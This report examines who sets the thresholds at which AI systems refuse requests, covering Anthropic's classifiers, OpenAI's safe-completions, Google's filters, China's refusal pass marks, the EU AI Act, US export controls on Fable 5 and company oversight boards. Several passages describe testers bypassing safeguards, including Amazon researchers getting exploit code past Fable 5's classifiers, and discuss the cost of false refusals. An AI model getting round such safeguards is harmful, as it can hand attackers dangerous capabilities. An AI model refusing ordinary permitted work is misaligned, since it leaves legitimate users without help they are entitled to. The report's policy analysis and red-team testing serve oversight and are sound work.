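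Before the launch, outside testers tried to defeat the cybersecurity safeguards. A public contest on a similar set of safeguards, which Anthropic estimates involved about 1,000 hours of effort, produced no method that worked across most tasks. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a partial bypass for single questions within hours, and after about two more days could sometimes extend it to several steps of a longer task. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model. The company expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but does not claim they are unbeatable. That expectation is an unusually concrete statement of what it considers good enough.

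Some users got looser limits from the first day. Cybersecurity organisations and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending important software, could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned a programme for selected life scientists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Each exemption thus covers only the user's own field, which limits the damage if the vetting fails. Anthropic also decides who counts as a legitimate researcher, and a student or a scientist at a little-known institute may struggle to qualify.

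Anthropic narrowed the biology block in August. Its successor model, Fable 5.1, is more capable at cybersecurity, so Anthropic again chose a wider margin. Even so, Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false refusals than Fable 5's did at launch. According to Anthropic's autumn 2026 help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, both models still send a large share of dual-use biology requests to Opus, including requests on virology, toxicology and drug design. The page also lists a fourth blocked area, a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced AI.

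### Who signs off

Anthropic's documents are clearer about who advises on these decisions than about who makes them. When the company rewrote its biology rules over the summer, internal and external experts commented on the changes before staff produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked it. External testers' findings inform the launch decision. Anthropic consults the US government when extending access to Mythos 5.

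The clearest individual authority belongs to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic executive. After the company's experts document what a new model can do and colleagues comment, this officer makes the final decision on how the model changes Anthropic's published risk assessment. The officer could make that judgement about the model as a whole without ever approving a particular cutoff. The launch post and the company's three later posts on the safeguards give no numerical cutoff, and they attribute the size of the safety margin to "we" without naming anyone who approved it.

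Few of Anthropic's competitors document even this much. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75 percent for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median score among the 12 companies was zero. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

### What OpenAI and Google do differently

OpenAI has moved part of the decision about what to withhold from the classifier to the model's own training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that a choice between full compliance and outright refusal works poorly in biology and cybersecurity, because a general answer may be safe where a detailed one is not. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework. The person may be preparing a holiday display or building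 a bomb.

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to give the most helpful answer that its safety policy allows, instead of first sorting users into good and bad. The GPT-5 system card reports that this made the model both safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse harmful requests, and that the remaining failures were less severe. The approach reduces the damage from false refusals, since a chemist with a legitimate question at least gets a partial answer. But it also makes the threshold harder to inspect, because the boundary is spread through the model's training rather than set by a single number that an outsider could ask to see or an official could order OpenAI to change.

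Google leaves much of the decision to its customers. Companies that build products on its Gemini models through the API can set filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters. According to Google's *Safety settings*, each filter has four positions. "Block most" blocks content with a low or higher probability of being unsafe, "Block some" blocks medium or higher, "Block few" blocks only high, and "Off" disables the filter. Customers can set each filter separately in every request. They cannot switch off the built-in protections against core harms, such as those to children.

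The current defaults differ sharply:

| Product | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1 | Classifiers on, with fallback to Opus in Claude's apps and a refusal through the API | Only Anthropic can change the classifiers. App users can turn the fallback off, and API customers can turn it on |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | The most helpful answer that the safety policy allows | OpenAI, by changing the policy and the training |
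| Google's Gemini API, for Gemini 2.5 and later | Adjustable filters off, core protections on | Customers control the adjustable filters, and only Google controls the rest |

Google has loosened its default filter setting in steps. In 2024, it applied "Block some" to every category unless the customer chose otherwise. By late 2025, the default was "Block none" for most categories in its newer stable models, and by October 2026 it was "Off". Google says the models are now safe enough for most uses. That may well be right, since a filter adds little if the model already declines to write the offending text. Google also advises customers to adjust the settings only if their product consistently needs it, so most probably keep the default. In practice, Google still sets the threshold for many products where the choice formally belongs to the customer.

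Customer control makes good sense for offensive language. The writer of a violent video game and the operator of a homework site need different filters, and each knows its audience better than Google does. Customer control makes less sense for content that could help someone hurt a third party, because a customer has even less reason than Google to take that harm into account. The Gemini API also filters content by the probability that it is unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may score as more probably unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although the second describes something worse. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the default method for API customers on Google Cloud uses both probability and severity scores.

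Google leaves the adjustable filter for a released model unchanged, which helps customers who rely on a fixed setting, because "Block some" should keep the same meaning until they change models. Anthropic updates its classifiers on a different schedule from its models. This lets it fix a weakness quickly, but a request that worked last week may now fall back to Opus.

### How well developers meet the five tests

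Developers do best on competence and access to evidence. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find new attacks and false refusals, and no outside body has comparable data. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards. When a reported bypass led the US government to impose export controls in June, the company trained a new classifier within three weeks. A developer can also adjust the cutoff along with the measures around it, for example by pairing a strict cutoff with a good fallback and exemptions for vetted users. An outside body that controlled only the cutoff could easily make a worse choice. Still, government testers found a weakness in the finished safeguards within a few hours, so the developer's knowledge of attacks is incomplete.

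The weak point is a lack of independence, because the same firm writes the rules, trains the classifier, chooses the tests, reports the results and sells the answers. The Responsible Scaling Officer may be scrupulous, but works for the company whose revenue is at stake. Even the definition of harm can serve the business. Anthropic plausibly argues that distillation could spread dangerous abilities without safeguards, but blocking it also protects the company from cheaper competitors. Billing for blocked requests raises a similar concern. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that the classifiers stopped before any output. By autumn, it charged for those stopped by the biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers. Anthropic says that this disrupts coordinated attacks and that these classifiers make the fewest false refusals. Still, a developer that earns money from refusals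 has a little less reason to reduce them.

A developer's profit motive can lead to a strict threshold as well as a lax one. Anthropic's wish to release Fable 5 early led to an extremely strict biology block. The company could also have held the model back until it had a better classifier, but it was the party with the most revenue to lose by waiting. Its decision may have been correct. An independent threshold-setter could have reached the same one, and people outside the company would have had more reason to trust it.

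Anthropic does fairly well at giving reasons. It published the categories, admitted that it was blocking harmless requests and explained why, but it has not said how many false refusals it would accept to prevent one missed harm. It offers less on appeals. A user who thinks a block was wrong can send feedback, which Anthropic uses to improve the classifiers, but Anthropic does not promise on its help page to rule on the individual case. Scientists and security professionals can apply to verification programmes, which is closer to applying for a licence than to appealing a decision.

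The people affected by these thresholds have given developers hardly any authority to set them. Customers can switch to another provider, but the potential victims of a misused answer have no such option. This lack of authority is tolerable for Google's harassment filters, because most of the consequences stay within the product. For biological weapons, it is a strong reason to let developers build and operate the guardrail while someone else makes the final decision on how much risk to allow.

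Mistakes also have uneven consequences for the developer. Customers notice false refusals at once and may leave within days, but a missed harm can go undetected for years, or happen to people who never learn that an AI system contributed. The law currently does little to correct this. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own published safety frameworks, but that what counts as a violation remains unclear. If a framework doesn't include a cutoff, it isn't clear that the developer violates the framework by changing the cutoff it uses.

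## When a regulator sets the threshold

Governments can overrule the companies that profit from AI answers, and they have used this power in very different ways. China has published pass marks for refusals, while the European Union lets developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk and then checks them. In June 2026, the United States forced Claude Fable 5 off the market until Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. That year, US officials also privately asked AI companies to pause research that could help break encryption.

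| Form of control | Case | What the state decides | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical standard | China's standard for generative AI services | What counts as harmful, and how many test questions a service may get wrong | The classifier and the cutoff |
| Review of the company's criteria | The EU's AI Act | Whether the criteria and safeguards are good enough | The criteria |
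| Approval or prohibition | US export controls on Fable 5 | Whether people may use the model | How to change the safeguards to win approval |
| Informal request | US request on cryptography research | What it would like the company to stop | Whether to comply, at least formally |

### China's pass marks for refusals

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. This national standard covers chatbots and other generative AI services for the public. At least 90 percent of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks. A service must also refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal or "unhealthy" content. It must answer all other questions, so a company can break the rules by refusing too much as well as too little.

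An appendix describes how to test a service with three banks of questions, which the company has to update at least once a month.

| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable output | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90 percent free of the listed risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
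| Questions to answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

Under these pass marks, the company chooses the cutoff. It can use any mix of training, classifiers and cutoffs that passes both refusal tests, and if no cutoff works, it has to build a better classifier. It gains nothing by switching to a more lenient estimator, because the tests are based on refusals, not scores.

The 5 percent limit on false refusals isn't directly comparable to the 0.1 percent that Anthropic's researchers allowed. Anthropic's figure was a share of ordinary conversations, most of which don't involve sensitive subjects. The Chinese questions concern subjects such as the political system, beliefs, ethnicity and history, where a nervous company is most likely to refuse.

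A sample of 300 gives a rather unreliable verdict. The pass mark for questions to refuse works out at 285. Suppose a service would refuse 93 percent of all such questions. In a sample of 300 it would refuse 279 on average, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.93 × 0.07), or about 4.4, so it could reach 285 with a little luck. The binomial distribution gives the chances of passing:

| True refusal rate | Chance of passing |
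|---|---|
| 93 percent | About 10 percent |
| 95 percent | About 57 percent |
| 97 percent | About 98 percent |

If a company could draw a new sample after each failure, the 93 percent service would have about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. If the sample had 3,000 questions and the passing percentage stayed the same, the service would almost never pass.

A service can also have a passing average while failing completely on one subject. The bank of questions to refuse must cover 17 kinds of risk but needs only 20 questions on each. In a bank of 500, a service that answered all 20 questions on promoting terrorism and refused the other 480 would have a refusal rate of 96 percent and would usually pass. A regulator worried about catastrophes would want a separate, higher pass mark for the most dangerous subjects.

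The greater objection is to what the standard counts as harm. Its list begins with violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and harming the national image. The list also includes discrimination, pornography and breaches of privacy. None of the 31 entries mentions biological weapons or hacking, although broader entries on terrorism, national security and content that other laws prohibit could cover them.

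The limit on false refusals gives political speech little protection. It stops a service from refusing all questions about Chinese history, but a critical answer could still fail the test of acceptable output. The easiest way to pass both tests is to answer every historical question in terms officials approve of. A user might learn more from an open refusal, which shows that something is missing.

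It is uncertain how strictly the authorities enforce the standard. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024), written when the standard was still a draft, explained that the "T" in "GB/T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. However, the final text states that the standard supports the filing and registration of AI services, so a company that needs to register may have little choice but to follow it. The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the authorities can enforce the more stringent measures when Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

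China's standard does well on competence, one of the five tests for a threshold-setter. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft it, as did universities and a police research institute. Their involvement brought technical knowledge, but it also let the companies help write the rules their own services must meet. The thresholds are public, and services must accept complaints and set a time limit for handling them. The standard gives no reason for the 95 percent figure.

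The Chinese case does worst on authority from those affected, since Chinese citizens cannot vote out the officials who decide what harms the national image. It also shows a gap in the independence test, which considers only revenue. A government may earn nothing from an answer and still have a strong interest in suppressing it.

### The EU's review of companies' own criteria

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The Act doesn't state how much of each risk is too much. Developers can show they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Under the code, a developer defines its own levels of risk for each kind of harm, mainly in terms of what the model can do. It then has to justify the levels it considers acceptable and leave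 a safety margin.

The European Commission reviews the result. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine developers up to 3 percent of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. American states are moving in a similar direction. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on regulating companies through the safety frameworks they publish.

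This arrangement suits a field where the developer has most of the evidence. The developer makes the first proposal, and an authority with no stake in its revenue can reject it. The Commission also answers to an elected parliament and to member governments, and a company can challenge a fine in court. But the Commission has little power over systems that withhold too much, because the Act punishes excessive risk, and a chatbot that refuses every toxicology question doesn't create a systemic risk.

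Review can also be slow. A developer may retrain a classifier in three weeks, while an official who doubts its criteria has to request documents, perhaps test the model, and build a case that will hold up in court. Because each company writes its own criteria, the Commission may have to argue about a different set every time.

### Deriving a common bar

Companies' thresholds can differ greatly, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in April 2026. OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5.5 because of its written cybersecurity threshold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack but crossed no written threshold, because Anthropic's policy had none for cybersecurity. Anthropic restricted the model even though its policy did not require it to.

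*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum standard for every company. A model would need extra safeguards once it could complete a standard 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network within a fixed computing budget. GPT-5.5 did this in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while earlier models never did. The rule also requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering it. But with the type of interval the paper uses, a single success puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run would still trigger the rule.

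They also estimate how much harm a model would add under different kinds of access. For each kind of attack, the expected harm per year is

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the damage from each success. Subtracting the harm expected without AI gives the amount that AI adds. Suppose AI raises the number of attempts at one kind of fraud from 1 million to 1.2 million a year and their success rate from 1 to 1.1 percent, and each success costs the victim $10,000. The expected harm rises from $100 million to $132 million, so AI adds $32 million.

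The researchers add up these differences for all kinds of attack, then multiply the total by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for public access through an API and lower for restricted access. It can exceed 1 for a model that anyone may download and modify. As a reference point they use $1 billion, the damage figure in California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk. These are their results for the most advanced models as of June 2026:

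| Who has access | Added harm compared with $1 billion a year |
|---|---|
| The public | Far above, at about $68 billion |
| The public, with ordinary strong safeguards | Above |
| Vetted users | Below on the central estimate, but only if audits confirm that the safeguards work |
| The developer's own staff | Clearly below |

To get from $68 billion to $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. A guardrail that missed 1.5 percent of harmful requests might not achieve this, because users can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1.5 percent chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 53 percent chance of getting at least one answer. A regulator that adopted such a target would therefore need to examine how well the developer vets users and detects repeated misuse, as well as the classifier's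 error rate.

The dollar figures are very rough. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The exposure factors are the researchers' assumptions. The result for public access doesn't depend on the exact baseline, because public access would add nearly $14 billion even with the lowest one. The result for vetted users is much less certain, because it depends on how well vetting works and nobody has measured that properly. California's $1 billion also refers to a single incident, whereas these estimates combine a year of mostly small crimes.

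The calculation also omits the model's value to defenders. About 73 percent of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other common attacks, against which automated defences are probably strongest. Even if defences prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain. But a regulator can't choose a sensible cutoff from the harm alone, because the rule p > B / (B + H) also requires a value for the loss from refusing a harmless request.

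Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to derive any numerical threshold for biological weapons. Most tests measure whether a model can supply information, but the hardest stages for an attacker often depend on materials and practical skill. This makes a common threshold hardest to set for one of the harms that most needs one. The researchers say outsiders can partly verify their cybersecurity minimum, but it can't yet be enforced because no public body has the power to audit every company against it.

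### The export controls on Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the licence requirement was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

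The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that recalling models over a single narrow bypass would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

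Administration officials described a much more serious failure. They claimed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A senior official accused Anthropic of not taking requests to fix the problem seriously. A source close to the company said Anthropic had never refused to fix anything, and that when officials first called, they gave no details and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

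Anthropic's account is the more specific of the two, but its comparison shows only that the output in the report was unremarkable. The more important question is what else the same bypass could have unlocked, and the public has only competing claims about that, with no test results. An emergency order can be reasonable when nobody yet knows how far a weakness extends, because the damage from waiting may be irreversible. That argument weakens with each day that officials could be testing the model.

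The suspension lasted about two and a half weeks. On 26 June, the government let around 100 organisations resume using Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, the worldwide shutdown is harder to justify.

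The settlement's burden fell on programmers, because the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how many more. The government never named a cutoff, but it made one known bypass extremely damaging for the company, and a company in that position has good reason to widen its safety margin. No official had to decide how many false refusals were acceptable in exchange.

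The shutdown also deprived defenders of the models. Even the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence and code-breaking, lost access to Mythos 5, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla had used the earlier Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws that it then fixed in one version of Firefox. Peter Swire, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that weakening banks abroad would hurt the United States too, because attackers can reach American systems through foreign partners.

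The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users from particular countries, yet applied to all foreign nationals. Export law also restricts the "release" of technology to foreigners, but a Fable 5 user gets answers without seeing the model's code or parameters, and the Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that users can copy the model's abilities through distillation. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order.

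The Commerce Department had often used private letters to restrict chip exports to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that an order this broad was unprecedented, and the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Bloomberg obtained the letter four days later. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

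Members of Congress questioned the procedure in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that officials were increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of through rules that apply equally to all.

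This form of control is fast, and the officials who used it did not depend on Anthropic's sales. They also worked for an elected government, though most of the people who lost access live in other countries. The process for giving reasons and hearing appeals was poor. Anthropic had to negotiate in private over evidence it had not seen in writing, and its customers were not involved. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk earlier in the year also raised a question of motive, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was targeting the company. Nothing public proves this, but a published standard for such orders would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

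Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have begun drafting a scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The rating would depend on how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it opens up, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A government could use such a scale to announce in advance which scores would lead to a warning, a deadline or a ban. The government should not simply adopt the companies' version, because they would benefit from setting a high score for any ban.

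### Approval powers in the bills before Congress

Anthropic itself objected to the procedure. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as a law sets out a fair and transparent process. Congress has several proposals for such a law. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced a bill in July to create a risk-based national framework. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

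By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the publication Transformer (December 2026), all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main powers |
|---|---|
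| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluations and the power to block a model, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and the government can require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

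Approval before release would avoid the abrupt withdrawal of a model that people already rely on. The regulator could also examine the classifier and its false refusals together, and make approval depend on both. Placing evaluators inside companies could give a regulator more evidence and make it less dependent on the developer's own figures, although evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for years may come to share their outlook.

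The main danger is delay. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, while Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with a more capable model within months. Requiring approval for every change to a classifier could also slow down repairs. A law could reduce this problem by requiring approval for new models and looser safeguards while letting developers tighten safeguards immediately. It would still need some limit on false refusals, since officials have their own reasons to be too strict.

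If a regulator could block models but had no binding standards for doing so, much of the Fable 5 problem would remain. The regulator would have clear legal authority to issue an order, but a company still would not know beforehand what level of risk would lead to one.

### Private requests from an intelligence agency

Governments can also influence a company without issuing an order. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared,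 among other things, that China might steal the research.

Press accounts differ on how forceful the request was. VandeHei wrote that officials "asked" for a pause, while Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, used "told" and reported that the agency was considering tighter restrictions. The difference may not matter much to a company that has seen what happened to Fable 5. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route for sharing models before release.

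*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on 5 December. The companies had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. The companies did not announce a pause in research, but they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

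Because of those safeguards, a request about research also affects what the public can ask a chatbot. A mathematics student may soon find a model refusing questions about the weaknesses of a common encryption method. The student won't be able to tell whether the company chose that cutoff freely, chose it to please the NSA, or would have chosen a stricter one on its own.

There are good reasons for some secrecy here. A detailed public explanation of the request could point attackers towards the weakness, and a formal rule might arrive after someone had exploited it. The NSA also has unusual expertise, and VandeHei regards its involvement as sensible and proactive. The agency made part of the matter public on 2 December, when it urged organisations to upgrade their encryption faster and cited private disclosures from AI companies.

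But the NSA is not a neutral judge of encryption research. Although it earns no revenue from a chatbot's answers, it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has its own interest in who learns about a weakness and when. The secrecy also made the danger harder for outsiders to assess. Caputo and colleagues describe a week of seemingly mixed messages from government and industry, when cryptocurrency prices plunged and even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how severe the threat was.

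The cryptography request may be part of a wider practice. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei describes the process as in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". In June, after talks with officials, OpenAI limited the initial release of three GPT-5.6 models to selected partners. Nextgov reported that the company did not want such reviews to become the permanent default.

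Informal requests least satisfy the duty to give reasons and hear appeals. A company or its users can sue over an export order, but a request gives a court little to review. A company that agrees to a request can present the restriction as its own policy, and officials avoid responsibility for any harm it causes. The government could keep the technical details secret and still report each request to a congressional committee, with its legal basis and an end date. Legislators could then question the officials who asked for a stricter threshold.

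## When an independent board holds the threshold

As far as public documents show, no independent board sets a numerical refusal cutoff for any AI system. A custodian board, a body outside the developer's commercial chain of command that sets the cutoff or approves changes to it, is still a proposal. But some companies have given outsiders part of the job. A trust picks most of Anthropic's directors, a committee of OpenAI's parent nonprofit can hold back a new model, and Meta has let a separate board overrule its decisions on individual posts since 2020.

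### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors pursue a stated public purpose along with profit. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company's main innovation was to add a trust that holds a special class of shares. Those shares carry no claim on profits, but they let the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, confirms this power. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) puts the majority at four of seven seats.

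The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. Anthropic says the trustees consult it on new trustees and have no financial stake in the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the nominating committee. No public authority takes part in the choice, nor does anyone representing the people a misused answer could hurt.

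*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, October 2026) lists four trustees and one empty seat. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The group is distinguished, but it would have to rely on others for expertise in virology and machine learning. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

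The trustees are also several steps away from any cutoff. They choose directors, the directors supervise managers, and the managers' staff adjust the classifiers. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, and that they do not approve individual refusals or changes to content filters. The Responsible Scaling Officer, not the trustees, has the final say on Anthropic's risk assessment. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) does close with about two pages of public comment from the trustees. If Anthropic wanted its board to approve looser cutoffs, the natural place would be the board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

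Choosing directors is an imprecise way to influence a cutoff, and it works only while the seats are filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in early October that one of the four board seats chosen by the trust had been empty since May. The trust's directors therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Critics have long doubted that the trust could stand up to shareholders. An early post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it on unpublished terms. The charter in force in early October contained no such override, according to loops, who presumed that any way to dissolve the trust was in the trust's own unpublished agreement. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version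 of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block major decisions under undisclosed rules.

The prospectus then added two groups of voters. A company owned by the seven founders gets 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, which does not extend to the trust's directors. Other employees get shares that vote only on "certain limited matters". Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The prospectus cover neither mentions this power nor lists the limited matters, so his reading is the main public evidence for it.

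If that reading is right, the trust is independent only as long as founders and staff don't unite against it. That takes more than a decision by management alone, and Anthropic's employees include some of the people most worried about its models. But employees also own shares in a company that earns more when Claude answers more questions. Anyone who sets up a custodian board should therefore publish, from the start, who can abolish it and by what vote.

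### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has more direct power. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company behind ChatGPT. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, says the committee effectively has a right of approval over safety and security, up to halting a release. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission in such decisions, while Anthropic's directors have to balance their company's mission with shareholders' financial interests.

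The chair is Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder listed the other members in 2024 as the retired general Paul Nakasone, the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. Fortune (2025) still counted four members. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on aligning AI with human interests, has since joined. He also advises the government testers at CAISI but will stay out of all model evaluations there, so CAISI loses his expertise on that work.

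The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more data had held up others. He reported no pushback. The public doesn't know which models were delayed or what changed in the meantime, so it can't tell whether the delays made anything safer.

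Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff for this work. As of September, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so most of the people who could order a delay were directors of the business that would pay for it. Christiano will only be an observer on the company's board. Kolter is also an observer, with access to all safety-related information, according to the news agency UNB.

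OpenAI has not published what counts as a "safety and security" decision. A launch clearly does, but the committee might not hear about an engineer who loosened a biology classifier three months later, although that change could matter just as much.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the longest-running test of having outsiders rule on a technology company's content decisions. Users of Facebook and Instagram can appeal to it when Meta removes a post or leaves one up, and Meta can refer cases itself. Meta has to carry out the board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. The board's recommendations on general policy are advisory, but Meta has to respond to them publicly.

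Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take that money back, but the board still has reason to care what Meta thinks because it needs a new grant every few years. Meta also picked the first co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other members.

In December 2025, the board reported that Meta had consistently followed its rulings on posts and had implemented 75 percent of its more than 300 recommendations. That is a respectable record, but it's the board's own count, and it gives a trivial recommendation the same weight as an expensive one. A company could reach 75 percent while rejecting every recommendation that would cost it real money.

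A withholding threshold is a general rule, so under Meta's arrangement the board could only advise on it. In January 2025, for example, Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. Three months later, when the changes had already taken effect, the board criticised them as hasty. It could still rule on individual posts, but only under Meta's new rules.

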